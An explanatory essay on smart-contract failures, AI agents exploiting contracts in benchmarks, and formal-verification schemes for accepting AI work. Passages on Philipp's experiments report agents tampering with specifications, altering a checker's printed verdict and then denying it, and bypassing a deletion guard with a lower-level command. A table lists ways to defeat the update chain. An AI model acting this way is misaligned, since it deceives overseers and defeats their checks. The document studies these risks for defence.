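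The DAO was an investment fund run by a contract, and its members voted on what to finance. bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* says the fund raised 12.7 million ether, then worth about $150 million, from 11,000 investors. On 17 June 2016 an unknown attacker took 3.6 million ether, or about $60 million.

Members were supposed to withdraw only their own share. The code relied on each withdrawal finishing before the same member could request another, but it sent the ether before updating the member's balance, so a recipient could request another withdrawal before the update. The usual fix for this enforcement failure is to update the record first, which is why the allowance contract adds a payment to *spent* before making the transfer. The security company Deja vu Security had reviewed the code before the launch, but there is no public record of a formal proof.

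According to Cryptonewz (2016), The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether until 27 July, which left 40 days to respond. Volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety. Then, on 20 July, about 85% of the miners who produced Ethereum's blocks switched to software with a special rule for block 1,920,000. Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that this block moved about 12 million ether, including what the volunteers had rescued, to a contract that would repay investors.

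The change, known as a hard fork, only transferred ether from a list of accounts, according to the specification in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*. The theft remains in the ledger, so Fortune (2016) wasn't quite right to describe the fork as a full rollback of the malicious transactions. People who rejected the fork kept running the old rules on a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the Ethereum Foundation's resources to the forked chain but didn't object to others continuing the old one.

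### Parity's frozen wallets

Companies used wallets from the software firm Parity to hold ether that no single employee could spend. Each wallet was a small contract that relied on a shared library contract for most of its code. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 became the library's owner by initialising it, which nobody had done before, and then used the owner's power to destroy it. According to Parity's count, quoted by Sophos, this froze 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The largest known victim was Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder, Gavin Wood, with $98 million frozen.

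Nobody stole any ether, and the wallets' rule that none could leave without enough signatures still holds. But ether can't leave even with enough signatures, so the wallets now resemble a checker that rejects everything. Parity had assumed that only wallets would ever have owners. The library followed its code at each step, so this was a rule failure, but in the library's rules rather than the payment rule.

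Parity said that the Ethereum Foundation's developers and others had audited the original wallet code, but Parity later restructured that code into a shared library. There is no public record of a formal proof. Even a proof that payments need enough signatures wouldn't have exposed the problem, which was that the code didn't guarantee that enough signatures could always move the money.

A GitHub user saw part of the danger and recommended initialising the library in early August, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity treated this as an enhancement and left it for a later update. It later admitted that it could have avoided the freeze by leaving out the function that destroyed the library, according to Finance Magnates' *Parity*.

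The wallets had the library's address fixed in their code, so their owners couldn't switch to a repaired copy. Patrick McCorry, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2017), said that only another hard fork could reactivate the contract. Developers proposed one, but Ethereum's users never agreed to it, and the ether is still frozen. The 2024 upgrade that restricted self-destruction would have prevented the accident.

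### Beanstalk's vote

Beanstalk issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and holders of another of its tokens voted on changes. According to Halborn, a security company, a proposal could take effect after 24 hours through an emergency route if two thirds of the votes supported it.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker used this route to pass a proposal that transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The attacker got the votes with a flash loan of over a billion dollars, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. A borrower takes and repays a flash loan within one transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the transaction reverts, so lenders need no collateral and will lend very large sums. Beanstalk lost about $182 million and the attacker kept about $76 million, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*.

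Of the four cases, Beanstalk is the clearest failure of the rule itself. The contract required two thirds of the votes, and the attacker got them by borrowing tokens. Beanstalk's developers had assumed that anyone with so many votes would have a lasting stake in the project. Counting only tokens that voters held at some earlier moment fixes this, because tokens borrowed during the vote no longer count.

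The 24-hour delay didn't help because it ran before the attacker had the votes. The proposal was public during that time but had no visible majority behind it. The contract then carried out the proposal in the same transaction that gave it a majority.

The security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk, but said that the deployed code differed from the code it had audited. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's developers disputed Omniscia's account. There is no public record of a formal proof, and a theorem that no proposal passes without two thirds of the votes would have remained true throughout the attack. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, it had replaced on-chain voting with a wallet that required signatures from several community members, so users had to trust those signers.

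### Balancer's rounding error

Balancer is an exchange whose contracts hold pools of tokens for people to swap. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, attackers took $121.1 million from version 2 of its contracts on 3 November 2025, and Balancer and its partners protected or recovered $45.7 million of that. Some other estimates are higher because they include losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code.

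Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they have to round. Balancer rounded one quantity down where it should have rounded up, so people sometimes paid slightly too little for a swap. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) quotes a code comment in which the developers said the impact of this rounding was "expected to be minimal". That was true for large amounts, since rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 loses less than a ten-thousandth of 1%. But rounding 17.9 down to 17 loses 5%, and the attackers found a way to make the amounts in a pool very small.

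Balancer had paid for far more checking than most projects. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the company's auditors reported the rounding problem in another type of pool in October 2021, but couldn't tell whether it was exploitable and marked it "undetermined severity". In September 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that attackers later emptied, but that review excluded the library containing the rounding calculations. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write that their security company, OpenZeppelin, had audited earlier versions that predated the flaw.

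Certora had also verified the pools formally. Its report *Stable Pool* (2022) said that the contracts were correct "with respect to the formal rules" that it and Balancer had written. Two of the proved properties concerned the tokens that represent shares in a pool:

- Users' shares never add up to more than the total supply of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

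Neither proved property specifies what a swap must cost, and the proofs used simplified versions of the mathematical functions, which can hide rounding errors. After the theft, Certora named two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one token for another and back should never produce a gain, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. Certora says it routinely proves such properties for other projects.

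The code broke the rule that a swap must not leave the pool poorer, so by that rule this was an enforcement failure. If the rules are taken to be the list of properties that Certora had proved, it was a rule failure, because the list was incomplete. A customer who hears only that a contract is "formally verified" can't tell how much the list leaves out.

Balancer paused every pool it could, but many of the affected pools had been running for years and the period for pausing them had expired (Payment Expert (2025)). ForkLog reports that validators halted Berachain, a blockchain with a copy of Balancer's code, to change its software, which an immutable blockchain supposedly rules out. In March 2026 the company Balancer Labs announced that it was shutting down, although the exchange would continue, according to The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026).

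### How well AI systems exploit contract flaws

Contracts are convenient for measuring how well AI systems can attack software. Researchers can copy a blockchain into a simulator, let an AI agent try to take the money, and see how much it ends up with.

In an Anthropic study from December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. With up to eight attempts per contract, the models together exploited 207, or 51%, taking $550.1 million in simulation. Their training data may have included accounts of many of these attacks, so the results on later attacks are more informative. Of 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, three models together exploited 19, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models had exploited only 2% of these. The dollar figure is less reliable than the success rate, because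 two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of it.

Xiao and colleagues also ran two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, which left a profit of only $109 per flaw. But most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could filter many of those out beforehand. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

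OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a second benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit serious flaws, taken mostly from public audit competitions. Cantina, a security company, lists the best results at launch:

| Task | Flaws | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 120 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Repair it | 45 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |
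| Exploit it | 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% |

GPT-5, released about six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, had scored 33.3% on exploitation. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives slightly different figures, 117 flaws and a top exploitation score of 71.0%, possibly because OpenAI removed some disputed items. OpenZeppelin (2026) had examined part of the collection and found at least four "high-severity" flaws that nobody could exploit. One supposed attack relied on subtraction wrapping around below zero, but the contract's version of Solidity reverts the transaction instead. An agent can therefore score points on a benchmark by reporting a flaw that doesn't exist.

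Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after all the models' release dates. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, all 110 attempts failed. Different test conditions seem to explain the contrast with Anthropic's results. Anthropic's agents started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, received information about the contract's balances, and had up to eight attempts. Peng and colleagues' agents had to collect the balance information and prepare the tokens they needed themselves.

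In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues updated Anthropic's benchmark in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, using 12 contracts whose exploits became public after 1 January. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 for $35 million in simulated revenue, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated revenue of recent Anthropic models has doubled every 0.7 months. Twelve contracts are too few to trust that rate, since one more success on a contract holding a lot of money can change it greatly. But anyone deciding how much money to put in a contract should assume that attackers have a model at least as good as Mythos Preview.

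### Using the same ability for defence

Developers can run these agents on their own contracts before deploying them. In Peng and colleagues' test, six of the 22 real flaws were found by all or nearly all the agents, so a cheap scan might have prevented those thefts. However, their best agent found only 47.5% of EVMbench's flaws, and the scoring didn't penalise false alarms. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents to find common mistakes first and leaving the rest to human auditors. People can also help the agents by giving them hints, which raised the exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7% in one EVMbench experiment.

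OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for defensive security work and free scans for widely used open-source projects. Anthropic published its benchmark's software so that developers could test their contracts with it, accepting that attackers could use it too.

Defenders of an immutable contract lose their advantage once it is deployed. They must find its flaws with the models available at the time, while attackers can try again with every better model that comes out. Finding a flaw later helps only if somebody can still act on it, and does so before an attacker. In Anthropic's study, an anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by one of the two newly found flaws and returned it to its owners.

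### Should anyone be able to change the rules?

Supporters of immutable contracts argue that a rule is only as trustworthy as whoever can change it. Beanstalk's assets were safe only while nobody hostile could win a vote, and Bybit's thieves used valid signatures to take control of a wallet. Opponents reply that flaws in an immutable contract can never be repaired. Trail of Bits notes that the industry didn't regard rounding errors as a major risk in 2021. Contracts written then still had to withstand attackers in 2025.

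A fork can repair an immutable contract, but only if enough people agree to it. Before The DAO's fork, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one". Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87% of the ether used in an informal vote supported the fork. Parity's users also needed a fork a year later but didn't get one. The DAO had held about 14% of all ether, while Parity's frozen wallets held about 0.5%, which may explain some of the difference.

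Most practical designs fall somewhere in between. Trail of Bits recommends limits on the rate of withdrawals, delays on changes, and "pause guardians" who can stop a contract. Another option is to allow only changes that make the rules stricter. The table gives a rough judgment of how each would have fared:

| Compromise | The DAO | Parity | Beanstalk | Balancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed upgrades | Too slow to stop the theft | Could have restored the wallets | Could have helped if the delay followed the vote | Too slow |
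| Emergency stop | Could have reduced the loss | No help | No help once the vote passed | Helped where it hadn't expired |
| Cap on withdrawals | Could have reduced the loss | No help | Could have helped if no vote could lift it | Could have reduced the loss |
| Stricter rules only | Could have blocked later withdrawals | No help | Would have forbidden the transfer | Could have closed the flawed pools |

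**Delayed upgrades** protect only users who notice a change and can withdraw their money in time. They also delay repairs. Rekt's *Balancer* says that the attackers needed just over an hour, so a fix that took two days to take effect would have come too late. A delay on payments works much better against theft. The DAO's waiting period held up the thief while everyone else was free to respond.

**Emergency stops** let someone freeze the money but not take it. That person could still demand a ransom to unfreeze it. Balancer guarded against this by letting the power expire, which left the pools where it had expired without this protection. It might be safer to keep the power permanently but make each pause end after a few days, with a gap before the next. People are also slow to react. Certora noticed the attack on Balancer half an hour after it began and took more than two more hours to identify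 the cause. An automatic stop would be faster, but an attacker might trigger it on purpose to keep the contract closed.

**Caps on loss** can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has identified. If a contract holds $100 million and lets out at most $5 million in any 24 hours, a thief gets at most $5 million if somebody stops the contract within a day of the first theft. But honest users can't all withdraw their money quickly, and a thief who uses up the cap each day keeps them waiting. The code for the cap must also work when the rest of the contract doesn't.

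A simpler cap is to keep little money in the contract. If the company tops up the agent's allowance with 700 tokens a week instead of depositing 10,000, it can lose only what the contract holds when a flaw is exploited, plus anything it adds before noticing. This limits losses from both enforcement failures and rule failures, and it would also limit the damage from a freeze like Parity's. It doesn't suit an exchange, which needs large pools to be useful.

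**Contracts that can only become stricter** accept a new policy only if everything it permits was already permitted. If P is the old set of permitted actions and P′ the new one, the condition is

P′ ⊆ P.

The company could lower the agent's limit or remove B from the list, but nobody could add C, not even a thief with the administrator's key. The contract can easily check that a change to a number or a list only makes the policy stricter. Checking this for a whole program is much harder, and people are bad at judging it by eye, as the discount rule in Cedar showed. The company also couldn't undo a change that made the policy too strict. If it removes both A and B, the tokens are stuck unless the contract always allows their return to the company. That exception would have to be right from the start because nobody could change it.

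A company can combine these ideas by letting its administrator tighten the allowance immediately but loosen it only after a week, with a second key that can cancel a pending change. A thief who steals the administrator's key could cut off the agent's payments, a nuisance that does little damage, but would have to wait a week before adding C. The company could cancel the change during that week if somebody noticed it and the thief hadn't also stolen the second key.

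## Can the three be combined to accept work from a system nobody trusts?

A proof checker, a signature and a policy contract can work in sequence, so that a program from an untrusted AI agent takes effect only after passing all three. The parts already exist, and a small example shows how they would fit together.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose a company's computers use a sorting program, and an AI agent offers a faster one. The company has already written a complete sorting specification S in Lean, one that badSort would fail. It has also deployed a contract that stores the digest H(S), the public key of a checking server, and the number of the current version, which is 7. The update goes through these steps:

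1. The agent submits the new program's source code and a proof that it meets S.
2. The checking server runs comparator with two kernels, and stops if either rejects the proof.
3. The server compiles the accepted source code into a file f and computes d = H(f).
4. The server signs the message (H(S), 8, d).
5. Somebody sends the message and signature to the contract. The contract verifies the signature, checks that H(S) matches its own record and that 8 is the next version number, and stores d as the approved digest.
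6. Each of the company's computers downloads f, hashes it, and installs it only if the result equals d.

Each part of the signed message prevents a particular swap. Without H(S), the server's signature on a program that met a weaker specification would also be valid here. Without the version number, an attacker could resubmit the message for version 5 and bring back an old bug. Without d, the signature wouldn't apply to any particular file.

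### A deception at each link

The contract never receives the proof. It treats the server's signature as evidence that the kernels accepted one, so the signature is a new way to get a bad file released. The other links bring their own weaknesses:

| Deception | What should stop it | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits a program that loses numbers | The kernels reject the proof | Both kernels have a flaw, or S omits a condition |
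| The agent's source code attacks the server during the build | The sandbox contains it | The sandbox has a flaw |
| Somebody replaces the compiled file | Its digest differs from d | The replacement happened before the server computed d |
| Somebody signs a file that no kernel has checked | The contract rejects signatures from other keys | A thief has the server's key |
| Somebody tells the contract to trust a different key | The contract has no function for that | The company kept an administrator's key that can do it |
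| Somebody installs a file by hand | The computer compares digests | An employee has turned off the comparison |

If each of these six weaknesses independently had a 1% chance of being present, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%,

and one is enough. A second kernel lowers the risk, but adding a signature doesn't work in the same way, because the kernels and the signature answer different questions, and an attacker can choose which to attack. Removing the signature would be worse, though, since anybody could then have any file approved.

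The server's key is the most attractive target because a thief who has it needs no proof. The company could run three servers with different kernels and administrators, and have the contract require signatures from two of them. It could also stop using a key and require a succinct proof that a kernel accepted the program, but it would then rely on the constraints that describe the kernel.

### Checkers written by AI agents

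A chain like this needs a sound checker for every kind of evidence, and writing one takes experts a long time. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) instead had AI agents write checkers for the answers of automatic solvers, such as the one behind Verus. The agents mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs.

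If a solver answers that some conditions can all hold together, it can supply values that satisfy them. If it answers "unsatisfiable", the user needs a certificate. Take four conditions on x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate first derives x from conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would make y false. It then derives a contradiction from x and conditions 3 and 4 in the same way. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search and can stay small.

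For each certificate format, the agents wrote a specification and a soundness proof in Isabelle, which generated a slow reference checker. For all but one format, other agents also wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. Verus relies on a solver called z3, so Philipp ran the new checkers on every answer z3 had produced during that verification. This isn't circular because the Isabelle checkers depend on Isabelle's kernel, which the agents didn't write, and not on Verus.

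Philipp assumed that an agent might weaken a specification, hide an unproved assumption, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or falsely report success. His threat model excludes attacks on the hardware and the operating system. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers from 20 Verus projects, but Philipp and his agents had written all 20, so this doesn't predict how well the checkers would handle other people's code. Philipp's project also found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including z3, and flaws in three existing proof checkers, one of which accepted a final contradiction with no supporting steps.

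Philipp then planted defects to see what would get through. The checkers and the program that validated Verus's translation stopped all 44 attacks aimed at them, but the tools that enforced rules on the agents initially let through 14 of 17. For example, one tool stopped agents from changing a frozen specification with a text editor but not with ordinary shell commands. After repairs, the tools stopped all 17, but Philipp designed the repairs with those attacks in mind, so this is limited evidence that the tools would stop others.

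Two of the failures would matter in the update chain. In one, a solver called Sundance ignored commands that limit where an assumption applies, so it produced a valid proof about a different problem, and a verified checker accepted it. In the other, an AI agent playing the attacker changed the function that prints a checker's verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. With a certain setting on, the altered checker rejected a false proof internally but printed that the proof was verified. A server that relied on the printed line would have signed a bad file.

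The checkers' specifications require only soundness, so a checker that secretly refused certain valid proofs, or copied its input to an outsider, would still satisfy them. All the agents also came from one family of models, so they may share blind spots.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

The update chain checks a program once, but an agent may take thousands of actions that each need approval. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that agents accompany an action with a succinct proof that it satisfies a formal policy.

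The method turns the policy into a formula whose value is 0 if the policy holds and positive if it doesn't. An equation t = t′ becomes (t − t′)². "And" becomes addition, because two numbers that can't be negative add up to 0 only if both are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication. The agent's allowance from the policy contract makes a convenient example. Number the recipients A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. A payment of v to recipient r is allowed if

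(r − 1)²(r − 2)² + L = 0,

where L is 0 if *spent* + v is at most 100, and 1 otherwise. Paying 60 to A gives 0. A further 50 to B gives 0 + 1 = 1, and 40 to C gives 4 + 0 = 4, so the policy forbids both.

This works because squares of ordinary numbers are never negative. In a finite field two failures can cancel, since 1² + 2² = 5, which is 0 modulo 5. A compiler for a proof system based on finite fields therefore has to encode policies differently. Gabbay says a practical version would use other encodings and suggests some proof systems that work with whole numbers.

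A certificate identifies the policy, the action and the settings of the proof system, and contains a proof that some private data w makes the formula equal 0. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails.

A simple allowance does not need a certificate, because the contract can do the addition itself. Certificates are more useful when the evidence is long or confidential, as when an agent must show that an invoice matches a secret supply agreement. But the proof shows only that a suitable w exists, so the agent could invent an agreement unless the public data include a commitment to the real one.

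Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the compiler translated it correctly. In June 2026 the scheme was still a design. Work on connecting it to existing proof systems was under way, and measuring the overhead of the proofs was left for later.

### When the update changes the checker

In the update chain, the agent may replace the sorting program but not S, the kernels or the contract. By contrast, the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, may rewrite any part of its own program once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

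The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and its own program, along with a utility function that scores outcomes. While one part of the program works on the machine's task, another searches for proofs. The machine makes a rewrite only if it proves that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

A Gödel machine accepts a rewrite of itself only after proving that this is better than continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. It therefore never accepts an improvement when it would do better to wait. This guarantee holds only if the machine's axioms are true. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because such proofs are extremely hard to find.

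A rewrite can also replace the machine's proof checker, which makes a single error much more serious. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one update in 1,000. If the checker is fixed, a user who accepts 1,000 updates can expect about one bad one, and can remove it once somebody notices. If any bad update can install a checker that accepts everything, the chance that this has happened after 1,000 updates is

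1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

and from then on every verdict is worthless. The new checker will not report the problem either.

Gödel's second theorem also creates a logical difficulty, because it implies that a consistent machine cannot prove in general that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true statements. The machine may be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

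*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) lets AI systems write code and proofs "but not the proof-checker". Philipp's agents did write checkers, but they had no control over the Isabelle kernel that checked the soundness proofs. The tools that protected the specifications were less secure because they ran under the same user account as the agents. An agent could have changed a specification with a Python script and then updated the stored hash meant to reveal the change. In one case, an agent was tidying up after an experiment when a guard blocked it from deleting a branch of the code. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

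A fixed checker still needs repairs, as the Collatz bug showed, and people can make them through a process that the producer can't use. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest "provable meta-contracts", which set the rules for changing other contracts, for example by a vote. Beanstalk's attacker won such a vote with borrowed tokens, so the rules for changing the checker need as much care as the checker itself.

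### Proposals to require proofs everywhere

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, propose that powerful processors run only code that carries a proof of safety. Tamper-resistant hardware would apply similar rules to drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous machines. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI systems would extract these and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

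They describe this as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must lead to harm, and a capable adversary may find it. This is right for a finite model of the computer. But a proof can exist and be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe. A proof also covers only the attacks that the model includes.

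*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, a sound limit on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. It considers only levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees.

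They also explain how errors in the world model weaken the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%. For a system that acts once a second, a 99% guarantee over a day requires ε to be about 1 in 8.6 million. This is a good reason to verify short periods of operation and make the system stop unless it passes verification again.

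Since then, AI systems have become much better at proving theorems, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected, and CryptoProver's agent verified a whole cryptographic library. Extracting algorithms from neural networks has moved more slowly. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example, in which an automatic method turned what a network had learned about addition into Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds all numbers correctly. The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, has funded projects on guaranteed safe AI, but by early 2025 even some supporters conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations.

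### Can a specification cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the code was free of certain bugs, not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

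DNA is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replied that the proposals include narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that can't make certain known pathogens. This goal is much more realistic, because the synthesiser can compare each order with a list. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would satisfy the specification.

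*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives a more general answer. A model can be safe to rely on without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might happen. For example, engineers may be unable to predict a machine's exact temperature but know it will stay below 50 degrees. If they prove the machine is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof holds whatever the actual temperature is.

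This works well for machines that engineers understand, but people are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. Somebody will do something that a short list leaves out, but few useful actions can be proved safe against a list of nearly everything people might do. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic asked how anybody could write such a model for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

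Dickson also claims that supporters promise a zero failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that guaranteed safe AI requires only a limit on the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about the 2024 paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about things an AI system provably cannot do.

Supporters also want monitors that compare the world model with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. A critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems unfair, because the guarantee assumes that the model is right, and a monitor tests that. But monitoring requires a safe way to stop. A self-driving car can often pull over, but a DNA synthesiser can't undo a sequence it has already made.

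An older objection is that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. When Dickson made a similar point, Omohundro replied that known physics already covers ordinary conditions on Earth. Missing data are probably the bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

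Dickson's last objection is that the system delivered may not be the one that was proved safe. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is valid, a buyer has to know that the machine in the room matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. This requires physical inspection, because a machine can't be hashed like a file. Dickson thinks the problem is even worse for a chatbot on the internet, because users can't tell which system is answering them. He overstates this problem, because a succinct proof can show that an answer came from a committed model, although producing one is still slow.

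### Work that nobody can certify

Many useful results have no certificate that a program could check. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as a medical agent that must diagnose diseases precisely and a household robot that must not harm anyone. These goals are reasonable but far from formal specifications.

Software has the same problem if its safety depends on other people's systems. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asked how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's old database server. A series of ordinary requests could trigger it, and the checker doesn't have the code of every server on the internet. Omohundro answers such objections by saying that people should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. That is good advice for a company that controls all its own software, but it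 doesn't help with somebody else's server.

Another objection is that verification takes too much effort. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doubts that it could compete with generally capable AI. The effort needed to produce proofs for ordinary programs has fallen quickly. Philipp's checkers took about 22 minutes on a laptop to certify and validate all 3,726 solver answers, slightly less than Verus had taken to verify the same projects. There is no comparable evidence for neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect extracted code to run as efficiently as the network it came from, but extracting an addition algorithm is far simpler than extracting a language model.

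A producer can also avoid the checker. Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own computers and factories somewhere hidden, where none of the safety rules would apply. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI system to run on one proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous. Countries would have to agree to build it and keep everyone on it, which a proof cannot make them do.

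In the update chain, the agent could bypass the kernels by persuading an employee to install a file by hand. The company can prevent this only if its computers refuse unapproved files from employees too.

### What is within reach today

The sorting update is feasible now because the specification is short and complete. Other results vary widely:

| Result | Possible check | Position in late 2026 |
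|---|---|---|
| A proof of a statement the user wrote | Lean kernels | In regular use |
| A program with a precise specification, such as a cipher | Lean or Verus | AI agents have verified whole libraries |
| A solver's claim that no solution exists | A certificate checker | Works for the formats that checkers support |
| A payment within fixed limits | A policy contract | In regular use |
| An answer from a particular AI model | A succinct proof | Works, but too slow for most services |
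| Safe operation of a well-understood machine | A world model, a proof and a monitor | Possible in limited conditions |
| Advice or DNA that is harmless in general | None | Nobody has an adequate specification |

Translating old programs into safer languages is a promising next step. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates C into Rust and proves that the two versions behave alike. Researchers have done this for some simple kinds of program. The old program supplies most of the specification, so nobody has to write it from scratch. But if the old program has a security flaw, the new one must behave differently on the inputs that trigger it, so somebody still has to decide which behaviour to keep.
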